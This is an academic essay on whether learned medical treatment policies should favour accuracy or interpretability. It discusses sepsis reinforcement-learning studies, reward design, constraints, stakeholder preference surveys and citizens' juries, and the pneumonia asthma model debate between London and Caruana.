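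This addresses the comparison with "never treat" but not the concern about how few patients match, since a treatment that one doctor in twenty chooses is still unusual. Komorowski and colleagues also showed that their model reproduced the actual death rate of 22.5% under the doctors' policy, but this tests the model where data are plentiful, not where the new policy departs from practice. They accept that evaluation from records is very difficult and describe the system as a proof of concept, far from ready for patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* went further, taking the results to suggest that such dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians".

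Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks on their 2025 rule for vasopressin, looking for hidden differences between patients. For example, following the rule should not predict whether a death falls in an odd or an even hour, and it did not. But the apparent reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant when the program worked in two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. A hidden factor that raised both the likelihood of matching the rule and the risk of death by 46% could explain the whole result. One such factor might be how soon doctors controlled the source of the infection, which the records did not include.

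The objective is also open to question. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, note that it subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Ignoring the slight discounting, dose reductions in 21 separate hours could therefore outweigh a patient's death. They also consider the benefit surprisingly large. In pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with a small benefit or none.

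For choosing between a card and a network, the most important gap is in the comparison with simple rules. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three, and all did worse than the doctors' practice. But these rules start vasopressin late; one waits until the norepinephrine dose passes 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas the learned policy started at a median of 0.2 and the doctors at 0.37. Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 as a fairer threshold. Until someone tests a rule like that, we can't tell whether the learned policy does better because it is complex or because it starts early.

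A badly chosen reward can account for all of a policy's apparent improvement. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied learned policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients and 14 versions of the reward. The final reward partly reflected how ill patients had been at the start. Patients with a good outlook therefore earned high rewards whatever their treatment, and a policy could look good by recommending treatment similar to theirs. Removing this effect more than eliminated the apparent gain over doctors. New policies for sepsis still rely on past records, as in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

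Gottesman and colleagues call interpretability a fallback for when quantitative evaluation cannot establish whether a policy is sound. Their program tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because so few of them had gone untreated that the records contained little evidence against it. A doctor would spot this mistake at once in a readable policy. But inspection is biased against surprising rules, since one that saves lives may also look like a mistake. A randomised trial could distinguish such a rule from a real mistake, and it would work equally well for an opaque policy.

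### Can the objective include everything that matters?

A defender of optimisation can accept all this and reply that if it matters whether doctors can follow the rule, the objective should have included that. Suppose the network saves 81 patients in 100 and the card saves 80, and the hospital values a readable rule as much as saving two more patients in 100. The card then scores 82 and the network 81, so the card is the optimal policy under the revised objective.

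This is formally correct. If the hospital can rank a finite list of policies consistently, we can give higher numbers to higher-ranked policies, and the hospital's choice will have the highest number. But we can assign the numbers only after the hospital has ranked the policies, so the hospital can't use them to decide the ranking. Brennan and colleagues describe a similar exchange in AI research, in which Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that a single reward can be enough for intelligence, and Vamplew and colleagues replied that specifying the reward may require knowing the right trade-offs in advance.

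Adding interpretability also changes the kind of problem. A readable policy and an opaque one can take the same action in every state, so no reward of the form R(s, a) can tell them apart. The objective has to score whole policies, for example as

J(π) = V(π) + λ I(π)

where I(π) measures how readable the policy is and λ is the weight on readability. Bellman's equation no longer finds the optimum, because the best action in one state now depends on how it affects the readability of the entire rule.

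The exact value of λ doesn't matter if every plausible weight favours the same policy. This partly answers the most common objection, that nobody knows λ. In the example, the card is better if readability is worth more than one life in 100, and no experiment can show whether it is. But a hospital can't avoid the trade-off by refusing to name a weight. If it picks the card, it has in effect valued readability at one life in 100 or more.

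A deeper reply is that some values have no common scale. Suppose a doctor, after careful thought, judges neither the card nor the network better overall. If the two were exactly equal, saving one more patient in 100,000 would make the network better. The doctor may reasonably deny that so small a gain settles the matter. The policies are then neither ranked nor equal, and no single score can represent that judgement, because a score must either put one policy higher or make them equal. The defender can answer that the doctor is merely unsure which policy is better. An observer would find it hard to tell this uncertainty from a real lack of ranking, and the doctor has to choose either way.

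People also discover some of their goals only when they see what a policy does, as with the burden of treatment, which the raw score in the colitis study left out. The defender can rightly say that they should correct the objective and optimise again, but somebody must first notice what is wrong, and that is easier when the policy is readable. This reply supports interpretability more clearly than the earlier ones, which show only that the weights are hard to set.

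### Rewards, limits and conditions on the process

Some ethical requirements seem to be limits rather than quantities to trade off against other goods. Brennan and colleagues point out that a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for breaking a rule. An infinite penalty also fails if every policy carries even a tiny risk of a breach, because all policies then score minus infinity. The usual solution is to cap the probability of a breach and choose the best policy within that cap.

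Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, uses two such caps. One is on the probability of a violation, and the other is on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Only policies that respect both compete on expected utility. The following invented figures show how a penalty and a cap can lead to different choices:

| Policy | Value | Chance of a serious breach | Value after a penalty of 50 per breach |
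|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 85 | 3% | 83.5 |
| Card | 82 | 0.5% | 81.75 |

The network wins under the penalty, but a 1% cap on breaches allows only the card. A penalty above 120 would also select the card, so the two methods can agree in a single case. But if the network's lead grew from 3 points to 30, the penalty would have to rise above 1,200 to select the card, while the same cap would still allow only the card. Someone still has to choose the cap, and Duffey accepts that this is a value judgement. Brennan and colleagues find that a hard prohibition protects best when a single violation would be ruinous, but does harm if the rule itself is wrong.

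A limit may apply in one situation and not in another. Suppose a hospital program can either send a patient's test results at once or first ask for consent. Sending scores higher on speed and asking scores higher on privacy, and the scores are the same whether the recipient is the patient's own doctor or an employer. The program should send the results to the doctor at once, but it must not do so for the employer. Any fixed weights on speed and privacy rank the two actions the same way in both cases, so they get one case wrong. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) prove this in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* for any two situations with matching scores and opposite requirements.

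They concede that the proof doesn't rule out a single score in principle, because a score that takes account of who the recipient is can separate the cases. The proof therefore supports a narrower claim, that someone must work out which facts matter before any weighting begins, and a defender of optimisation can accept this. Zhou and colleagues turn this claim into a test of when one score is good enough. The score must rank actions much as a responsible person or institution would, its preferred action must rarely break a constraint that applies, and neither result may get much worse in unusual or hostile conditions. They wrote the test for general-purpose AI systems, but a hospital could apply it to a treatment policy, provided its doctors agree on which actions are right.

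Other requirements concern how a policy reaches its actions. A bank may have a duty not to use ethnicity in its loan decisions. Two policies could approve the same applicants while only one uses ethnicity, and neither a reward for outcomes nor a cap on bad outcomes can distinguish them. To enforce the duty, the bank has to inspect the policy or test how it responds when only the applicant's ethnicity changes. Inspecting an interpretable policy can provide evidence that it meets this ethical requirement, which more accurate estimates of its value cannot.

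Being optimal does not satisfy such a requirement. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) discusses Nora, a competent job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. The algorithm rejects her partly because it minimises a particular measure of error, and a different measure might have led to a different result. This helps explain the rejection, but justifies it only if the employer can defend the choice of measure.

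Even methods described as using constraints may treat them as rewards. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf et al., 2018) trained one policy to score points in the game Pac-Man and another to imitate players who followed unstated rules. A third component chose between them at each step to maximise a weighted combination of points and rule-following, so enough points could outweigh a rule. An observer can see which policy is acting at each step, and therefore whether the agent is following the rules or pursuing points, but both policies may be opaque.

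### Satisficing, robust choice and moral uncertainty

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time and knowledge satisfice, meaning they set a level they regard as good enough and take the first option that reaches it, rather than looking for the best one. If nothing reaches the level, they lower it. Unlike ε-optimality, this requires no knowledge of the optimum. A hospital might accept any policy that reliably saves 79% of patients. If the card and the network both qualify, the hospital can choose the card because it is readable. But satisficing alone does not favour the card, since a hospital that tested the network first could stop there.

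Robust methods look for a policy that does tolerably well under every model people take seriously, without assigning probabilities to the models. For the imaginary patient who starts well, recovery rates of 0.6 and 0.35 give these results:

| Policy | Value if recovery is 0.6 | Value if recovery is 0.35 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only when ill | 8.52 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 0.18 |
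| Never treat | 8.04 | 8.04 | 8.04 | 0.48 |

Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true recovery rate. Never treating gives the highest guaranteed value, while treating when the patient is ill limits regret. So robustness can mean different things, and choosing between them is another judgement about values. Each version favours some kind of caution, but none favours interpretability, because an engineer can also train a large network to be robust. A readable policy has an advantage only against dangers missing from the models, because a person reading the policy might notice them.

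Moral uncertainty is doubt about which ethical view is correct. One approach is to average over the views, as with any other uncertainty. Suppose a hospital is 70% confident that only survival matters, which makes the network better by 1 point, and 30% confident that doctors must be able to give patients reasons, which makes the card better by 4. The expected advantage is 0.7 for the network and 1.2 for the card, so the hospital would choose the card. If the second view makes the card better by only 2 points, the card's expected advantage falls to 0.6 and the hospital would choose the network. Neither view provides a way to convert its points into the other's, so this is the problem of the unknown weight again. The hospital could instead follow the view it finds most likely and choose the network. Moral uncertainty supports the readable policy only to the extent that one of the views already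 values reasons.

### Describing doctors' decisions without assuming they are right

When the objective is in doubt, one option is to study what experienced people do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from their decisions, but it usually assumes that those decisions are optimal. If doctors order too few scans because they misjudge the risk, the method may wrongly attribute this to a belief that scans are costly. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük et al., 2023) drops this assumption. Its method, Interpole, estimates what a doctor seems to believe about a patient, how those beliefs change with each test, and which action tends to follow, allowing for both mistaken beliefs and poor actions.

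They applied it to 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study, whose doctors decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. A belief is a set of probabilities for three conditions: normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. We can picture it as a point in a triangle with one condition at each corner. Each action also has a point, μₐ, and the doctor is more likely to choose an action the closer its point is to the current belief, b:

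π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η ‖b − μₐ‖²)

When η is large, the doctor nearly always takes the closest action, and the boundary between ordering a scan and not ordering one is a line across the triangle, which a doctor can read directly.

In a simulation where the doctor overrated a test's ability to detect disease, Interpole correctly found that the doctor declared patients healthy at about 90% confidence. A competing method that first estimated how the test really worked gave a figure of about 70%. On the real data, Interpole predicted doctors' choices about as well as an opaque network (AUC 0.60 versus 0.61), but neither predicted them well, since guessing gives 0.5.

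Hüyük and colleagues also showed the results to nine clinicians from four countries. All nine preferred a chart of changing beliefs to the raw history of tests and actions, and seven preferred the decision boundaries to a reward function. This suggests a doctor's rule is easier to discuss as a boundary than as a set of rewards. But the survey was very small and measured only the clinicians' preferences, not whether they understood the policy better or could find its mistakes.

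Interpole also flagged decisions for review. In 6.5% of patients, a scan seemed to come late and was immediately followed by near-certainty that the patient was deteriorating. Separately, 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no likely result would have changed the doctor's beliefs much. Hüyük and colleagues judged lateness against the typical policy in the data, which reflects what doctors usually did, not necessarily what they should have done. Someone who knows the patients would still have to decide which of these cases were errors.

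## Whose preferences count, and what people choose when accuracy and explanation conflict

When the objective of a treatment policy is in doubt, the views of patients and hospitals matter as well as those of doctors. Patients live with the results, hospitals pay for the policy, and both may want something different from the doctor who has to follow it. Before we can say that a policy is aligned with its stakeholders, we have to settle who they are, what counts as serving each of them, and what to do when they disagree.

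### Three readings of stakeholder alignment

Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, give an exact definition for AI agents that work on someone's behalf. An agent is aligned with a stakeholder if the objective it pursues, û, puts outcomes in the same order as the stakeholder's own utility, U*:

û(y₁) > û(y₂) if and only if U*(y₁) > U*(y₂)

for any two outcomes y₁ and y₂ that the agent might produce. Matching the order is enough when the agent picks the outcome directly, such as which draft of a report to hand over. It is not enough when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose a patient values death at 0, survival with a disability at 0.9 and full recovery at 1, while the policy's objective values the disability at only 0.1. The order is the same. But if one treatment always leaves a disability and another brings recovery or death with equal probability, the patient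 prefers the first (0.9 against 0.5) and the objective favours the second (0.5 against 0.1). Under uncertainty, the objective must also match how much better one outcome is than another.

This definition uses the preference reading of stakeholder alignment, on which a policy is aligned to the degree that it satisfies the preferences people have now. On the interest reading, a policy is aligned to the degree that it does what is good for people, even if they would choose otherwise. On the acceptability reading, it is aligned to the degree that each person could accept it after reflection, knowing how it works out for them and for everyone else.

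The ranking of two policies can depend on which of these readings is used. For example, a benefits office might have to choose between a readable points list and an opaque network for deciding claims. Of every 1,000 people entitled to the benefit, 100 have irregular earnings.

| Wrongful rejections | Points list | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Among 100 people with irregular earnings | 6 | 30 |
| Among the 900 others | 54 | 10 |
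| Total | 60 | 40 |

Suppose seven in ten claimants say they prefer the list because they assume that simple rules make fewer mistakes. The list then satisfies more current preferences. If every wrongful rejection does the same harm, the network serves claimants' interests better overall. The acceptability reading compares individual complaints. People with irregular earnings face a 30% risk of wrongful rejection under the network instead of 6%, while everyone else faces a 6% risk under the list instead of about 1%. People with irregular earnings therefore have a much larger complaint, so the list is easier to justify to each person. The preference and acceptability readings both favor the list here, but only by coincidence. If the office published the error rates, most of the 900 people without irregular earnings would probably come to prefer the network, but the 100 with irregular earnings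 would have as strong a complaint as before.

Besides claimants, the stakeholders include the caseworkers who use the policy and the office that operates it. Caseworkers may want reasons they can give over the phone, and the office may care most about cost and speed.

### What people choose on a slider

Most of the evidence concerns the preference reading, because researchers can ask people what they want. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants first rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable, even if it performed accurately, in uses ranging from organising photographs to reviewing parole. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was about 3.7 in representative samples from both countries, and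 high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones.

Nussberger and colleagues then separated the effects of high stakes and scarcity by varying each within the same story, for example by changing how much vaccine was available. High stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The system's accuracy made little difference, and people rated explanations as more than moderately important whether it was right 60% or 90% of the time.

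In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". Negative numbers indicate a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 among 1,344. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 in each study, so the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. People preferred accuracy on average, but many must have preferred explainability.

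High stakes and scarcity, which had made people value explanations more, moved them towards accuracy when the two conflicted. The effects were very small in the larger study, where each participant saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. Nussberger and colleagues report standardised effects of 0.06 for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity, and the interval for scarcity includes zero. The raw shift for stakes, 0.28 on the slider, is about a fifth of the standard deviation, which is larger than 0.06 but still small. The effects were larger when people saw high and low stakes side by side. This evidence is too weak to conclude that the public firmly wants opaque systems for the most serious decisions.

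A more basic problem is that the slider's explainable end is not a real option, because nobody would use an AI that was not at all accurate, however well they understood it. The hospital choosing between the card and the network has to decide whether a readable rule is worth one patient in 100, and it can't work that out from a position on the slider. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more valuable.

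### Citizens' juries

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more realistic options and much more time. In 2019, two juries of 18 members of the public met for five days each, in Manchester and Coventry. They heard expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios and voted on which of three systems to use in each. These are the combined votes:

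| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | Almost no explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons help explain the difference. A correct diagnosis saves lives, and some jurors noted that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached it. One compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there is always one best candidate, and they thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and doubted that a machine could judge whether someone would reoffend. Their doubt about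 the machine's judgment is partly about accuracy, because people who doubt a system's predictions have less to lose by choosing an explainable one.

Two things may have exaggerated the contrast. The witnesses in the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients, while those on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. If the juries had heard from a rejected applicant or a prisoner, they might have voted differently. The juries were also small, and they disagreed in the recruitment scenario. The Manchester jury split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one.

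Doctors seem to have different preferences from patients. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though the respondents did not have to give up any accuracy for it. They suggest that patients already rely on someone whose reasoning they can't check, while doctors are used to making the decision and answering for it.

### Choosing a system for other people to use

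Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to imagine choosing one of three systems for an organisation. The first was 75% accurate and fully transparent, the second 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third 95% accurate and not transparent. The average choice and its spread imply that about a third of participants picked each system, so about a third accepted five times as many errors as the most accurate system would make in return for full transparency.

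Preferences also varied by field here, with the odds of choosing a more accurate system 1.7 to 1.9 times as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. But even for the eye disease, the preference for accuracy was far weaker than in the juries. According to the fitted model, between a third and a half of participants in the medical scenario chose the most accurate system, compared with about nine in ten jurors. Participants spent about seven minutes on the whole questionnaire and heard no witnesses, and the disease does not kill. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

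Half the participants read that a system was right 95% of the time and half that it was wrong 5% of the time, and the descriptions of the other two systems varied in the same way. The wording had no clear effect on which system they chose, but those who read about accuracy later rated their system slightly more competent and trusted it slightly more. A supplier can therefore raise trust without improving the system, so high trust is poor evidence that a system serves the people who trust it. Hunsicker and colleagues also told some participants that they would have to justify their choice, but the effect of this depended on which participants the analysis excluded.

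### Surveys with the opposite result

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of 3,513 people in the UK, found that 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% thought accuracy was more important. These results seem to contradict those of Nussberger and colleagues, who asked different questions. The survey's respondents chose between general statements about automated decisions, without being told the field or how much accuracy they would lose. Among people aged 55 and over, the most popular answer was that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. This is an objection to automated decisions and shows little about how much accuracy someone would give up for an explanation.

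Even when asked specifically about medicine, people don't always put accuracy first. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients chose between systems that differed in several features. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of the weight in their choices and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. Such percentages depend on the range of options. If the systems differ only slightly in accuracy but range from no explanation to a complete one, explainability will carry more weight, even among people who would never accept a large loss of accuracy.

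People may also mean more by "accuracy" than researchers do. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about systems for medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants had to trade fairness and security against accuracy and privacy, though the study didn't test explanations. They often regarded an unfair or manipulated result as inaccurate. Someone who chooses "accuracy" in another survey may therefore want fair treatment as well as fewer errors. In three of the four fields, participants preferred a human decision to an automated one, partly because they thought a person could consider things missing from the data.

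These studies suggest that people want explanations but that many will give them up for enough accuracy, more readily in medicine than in hiring or criminal justice. None of the studies establishes how much added accuracy people generally require to give up an explanation.

### Claimants and everyone else

An average can also mask the preferences of the people a policy affects most. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the US and UK whether a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI should decide benefit claims. The results show how well the public's preferences represent those of claimants, but not what claimants think about explanations, because the trade-off was between speed and accuracy.

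In a representative American sample, participants would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. But claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. Only about one participant in five was a claimant, so the overall average is about 1 point from the non-claimants' average and nearly 5 points from the claimants'. A British study of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, found a similar gap of 5.7 points.

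Dong and colleagues also asked each group to predict the other's answers. In the British study, which paid participants for every close prediction, claimants were right on average about non-claimants, but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits made no clear difference. In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and each group misjudged how much accuracy mattered to the other. Claimants in that study gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

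These gaps are modest, so many claimants and non-claimants must share the same views. Still, non-claimants' errors are a good reason to ask claimants directly instead of having officials or voters imagine their position. The Ada Lovelace Institute found a larger difference over facial recognition in policing, which worried 39% of the public but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people.

### Combining priorities that conflict

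Researchers can learn people's priorities by asking them to rate options, rank them or choose between pairs. Rankings can also simply start a conversation. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) asked finance professionals to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed and to explain their order, but did not analyze the results statistically. In Masters and colleagues' method, the stakeholder answers a few questions, and a program turns the answers into a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of how well it meets each criterion. The stakeholder can read and correct the list, but the method assumes a single stakeholder with consistent preferences.

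When several people choose, the winner can depend on whether we count first choices or compare the options in pairs. In the criminal justice scenario, the fully explained system had the most first-choice votes, with 15 of 36. The jurors named only their first choice, but if the eight who chose the most accurate system had the partly explained one as their second choice, the partly explained system would beat the fully explained one by 21 votes to 15 in a pairwise comparison.

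Sometimes comparing pairs produces no winner at all. Suppose equal numbers of patients, doctors and managers rank the card, the network and a hybrid of the two:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Network | Hybrid | Card |
| Doctors | Hybrid | Card | Network |
| Managers | Card | Network | Hybrid |

Two groups out of three prefer the network to the hybrid, two prefer the hybrid to the card, and two prefer the card to the network. Whatever the hospital picks, a majority would rather have something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it gives no single person the power to decide everything.

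The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each option points for its position in each person's ranking, but whether one option beats another can depend on how people rank a third. Adding up the strength of people's preferences uses more information, but it requires a way to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

An organisation may also adopt someone else's way of balancing these interests without noticing. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, had commercial language models rank groups of stakeholders in business decisions and used Borda points to turn the rankings into weights. Park also compared Meta's Llama model before and after the training meant to align it with its maker's values, and found that the training changed how the model prioritised the groups without making it neutral between them. A company that buys such a model can change its instructions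 but not how it was trained.

### What people's preferences can justify

When everyone has to live under the same policy, a majority vote is a reasonable way to choose between options that are acceptable to all, but it does much less to justify a policy to the people it harms. In the benefits example, the 900 could vote for the network and leave people with irregular earnings five times as likely to lose money they are owed. Restricting the vote to claimants wouldn't protect them, because they are a minority of claimants too. If people have a moral right to reasons, a majority can't waive that right for everyone else, though each person may be able to waive their own.

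A minority's preference for explanations also has limits. Five of the 36 jurors wanted the partly explained system for diagnosing strokes. If a hospital adopted it for everyone, the other 31 would face more misdiagnoses in exchange for explanations they had said they could do without. Nussberger and colleagues imagine health services letting patients choose between a more accurate system and a more interpretable one. That would avoid the conflict when one patient's choice doesn't affect another's treatment, but it would not work for kidneys, because a worse match for one patient can waste an organ that another needed.

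People probably can't judge a loss of accuracy from experience, either. A patient notices when nobody can explain a decision. But if the card saves 80 patients in 100 and the network would have saved 81, no family can know that the network would have saved their relative. People who judge by what they have seen will therefore tend to undervalue accuracy. Some benefits of explanation are just as hard to see, such as when a doctor catches a mistake before it reaches the patient.

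Giving people the figures, as the juries did, shows them the loss only if the figures are right. The jurors knew that the unexplained system was the most accurate because that was part of the scenario. A hospital has only an estimate, which the optimizer's curse probably inflates. The 31 votes for the unexplained stroke system are therefore good evidence that people want the more accurate system when they are sure which one it is, but weaker evidence that they would accept an opaque policy whose advantage no trial has confirmed.

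## The case for putting accuracy first, and the replies

Most of the jurors who considered stroke diagnosis would have given up an explanation in return for a more accurate system. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, this is often the right choice. His opponents hold that doctors must be able to justify what they recommend, so medicine should accept some loss of accuracy to get models that doctors can follow. London's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

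1. Medical theories about why diseases develop and treatments work are often incomplete or wrong.
2. The results of careful tests are usually firmer than the theories that people offer to explain them.
3. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque, so medicine does not meet the standard that critics set for machines.
4. A less accurate model exposes patients to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
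5. So, without concrete assurance that other benefits outweigh this harm, a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice".

### Treatments that work without an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than people who took neither, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

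London finds support in Aristotle, who contrasted people who know why a remedy works with "empirics", who know only from experience that it works. An empiric who prescribes chicken can do more for a patient's health than a theorist who knows only that lean meat is healthy. Aristotle thought that when we can't have both kinds of knowledge, knowing the particular facts matters more for acting successfully. London accepts that some fields can demand explanations. Structural engineers, for example, understand loads and materials well enough to explain their decisions about a bridge. His argument applies to fields where people know much less about causes, including much of medicine.

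The drug examples, however, concern why a treatment works, whereas interpretability concerns how a policy chooses the treatment. Anyone can follow the policy "Give lithium to patients with bipolar disorder," even if nobody knows what lithium does in the brain. The imaginary card for vasopressin is readable in the same way. So the first two premises show that a doctor may use a treatment without understanding its mechanism, but not that a doctor may follow a rule without knowing what it takes into account.

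London needs the third premise for that. Patients often differ from trial participants, so doctors adjust for age, other illnesses and other factors. Often nobody can say what information went into the adjustment, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have made the same one. London compares this judgement to a neural network inside the doctor's head, and adds that a computer's network is easier to test and improve.

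The second premise also limits London's argument to models that have been tested. He would restrict each system to tasks for which researchers have confirmed its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular uses. Before hospitals adopt a system, he wants trials that compare it with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients. The sepsis policies whose value researchers estimated from old records do not meet this condition, so his argument gives no reason to use them yet.

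### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project tested whether computers could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, their AUC for ranking patients by risk was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. On another, they led by only about 0.02.

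The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Without it, their risk would have been much higher.

Some invented numbers show why this is dangerous. Suppose 11% of patients without asthma die and 6% of patients with asthma do, but 20% of those with asthma would die if sent home. A model that predicts 6% for patients with asthma is right about the records, including any that researchers hold back to test it. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will choose the patients with asthma, who most need to stay.

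Nobody could see what the networks had learned, but the team reasoned that if the rule-based method had found this pattern, the networks surely had too. The team could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they worried that there might be similar patterns nobody knew about. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

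Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the smaller-gap data set, which has 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They fitted an additive model, with a risk curve for each fact and a few charts for pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a large committee of trees. According to the AAAS conference summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it was also as accurate as the best of the original networks. By then, choosing a readable model for this problem no longer meant accepting lower accuracy.

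The curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients received care earlier. An odd shape in the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

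London argues instead that the model is right about asthma, and not biased at all, when it is used to predict which patients are likely to die under ordinary care. A hospital could use it to find patients who need more than ordinary care. The mistake is to use it to predict who would die without treatment. Everyone's outcome in the records reflects the care they received, so correcting the figure for asthma leaves the same distortion in the rest of the model. With full data on treatments, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

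The two sides largely agree on this diagnosis. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unedited model as correct for insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The two sides differ over how to prevent the mistake. London would allow the model only for the task on which researchers had confirmed its accuracy, which would have ruled out using it for admissions.

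But London's account leaves out how the problem came to light. He describes a neural network that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The project actually found the pattern by reading a set of rules, which harmed no one, and only inferred that the networks shared it. More testing on old records would not have exposed the pattern, since it makes predictions about those records more accurate. A trial in which the model decided admissions might have exposed it, but would have put patients with asthma at risk. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, notes that collecting the correct data would be unethical.

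London can reply that readers notice only what looks odd to them. They will miss a misleading pattern that matches doctors' expectations, and by his first premise those expectations are often wrong. An expert who deletes the curve for chest pain may be removing a distortion or a real effect. Caruana and colleagues recognise this risk. They recommend investigating the chest-pain pattern before editing it and warn that their curves show correlations, not causes. The case therefore supports reading a model before testing it on patients, but the test is still needed.

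### Does a more accurate model mean healthier patients?

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, regard London's comparisons with unexplained drugs and doctors' opaque judgement as a powerful objection to banning opaque systems altogether. But a readable system can still be better than an acceptable opaque one. They mainly dispute the fourth premise, that greater accuracy leads to healthier patients. A model usually just advises a doctor, so patients benefit only if the doctor responds well to the advice.

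Doctors may reject advice that they cannot interpret. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people ignore an algorithm even though following it would give better results. They report that this happens more often when the algorithm seems opaque. In one study, some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge themselves. For that purpose, knowing why the system picked an area may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

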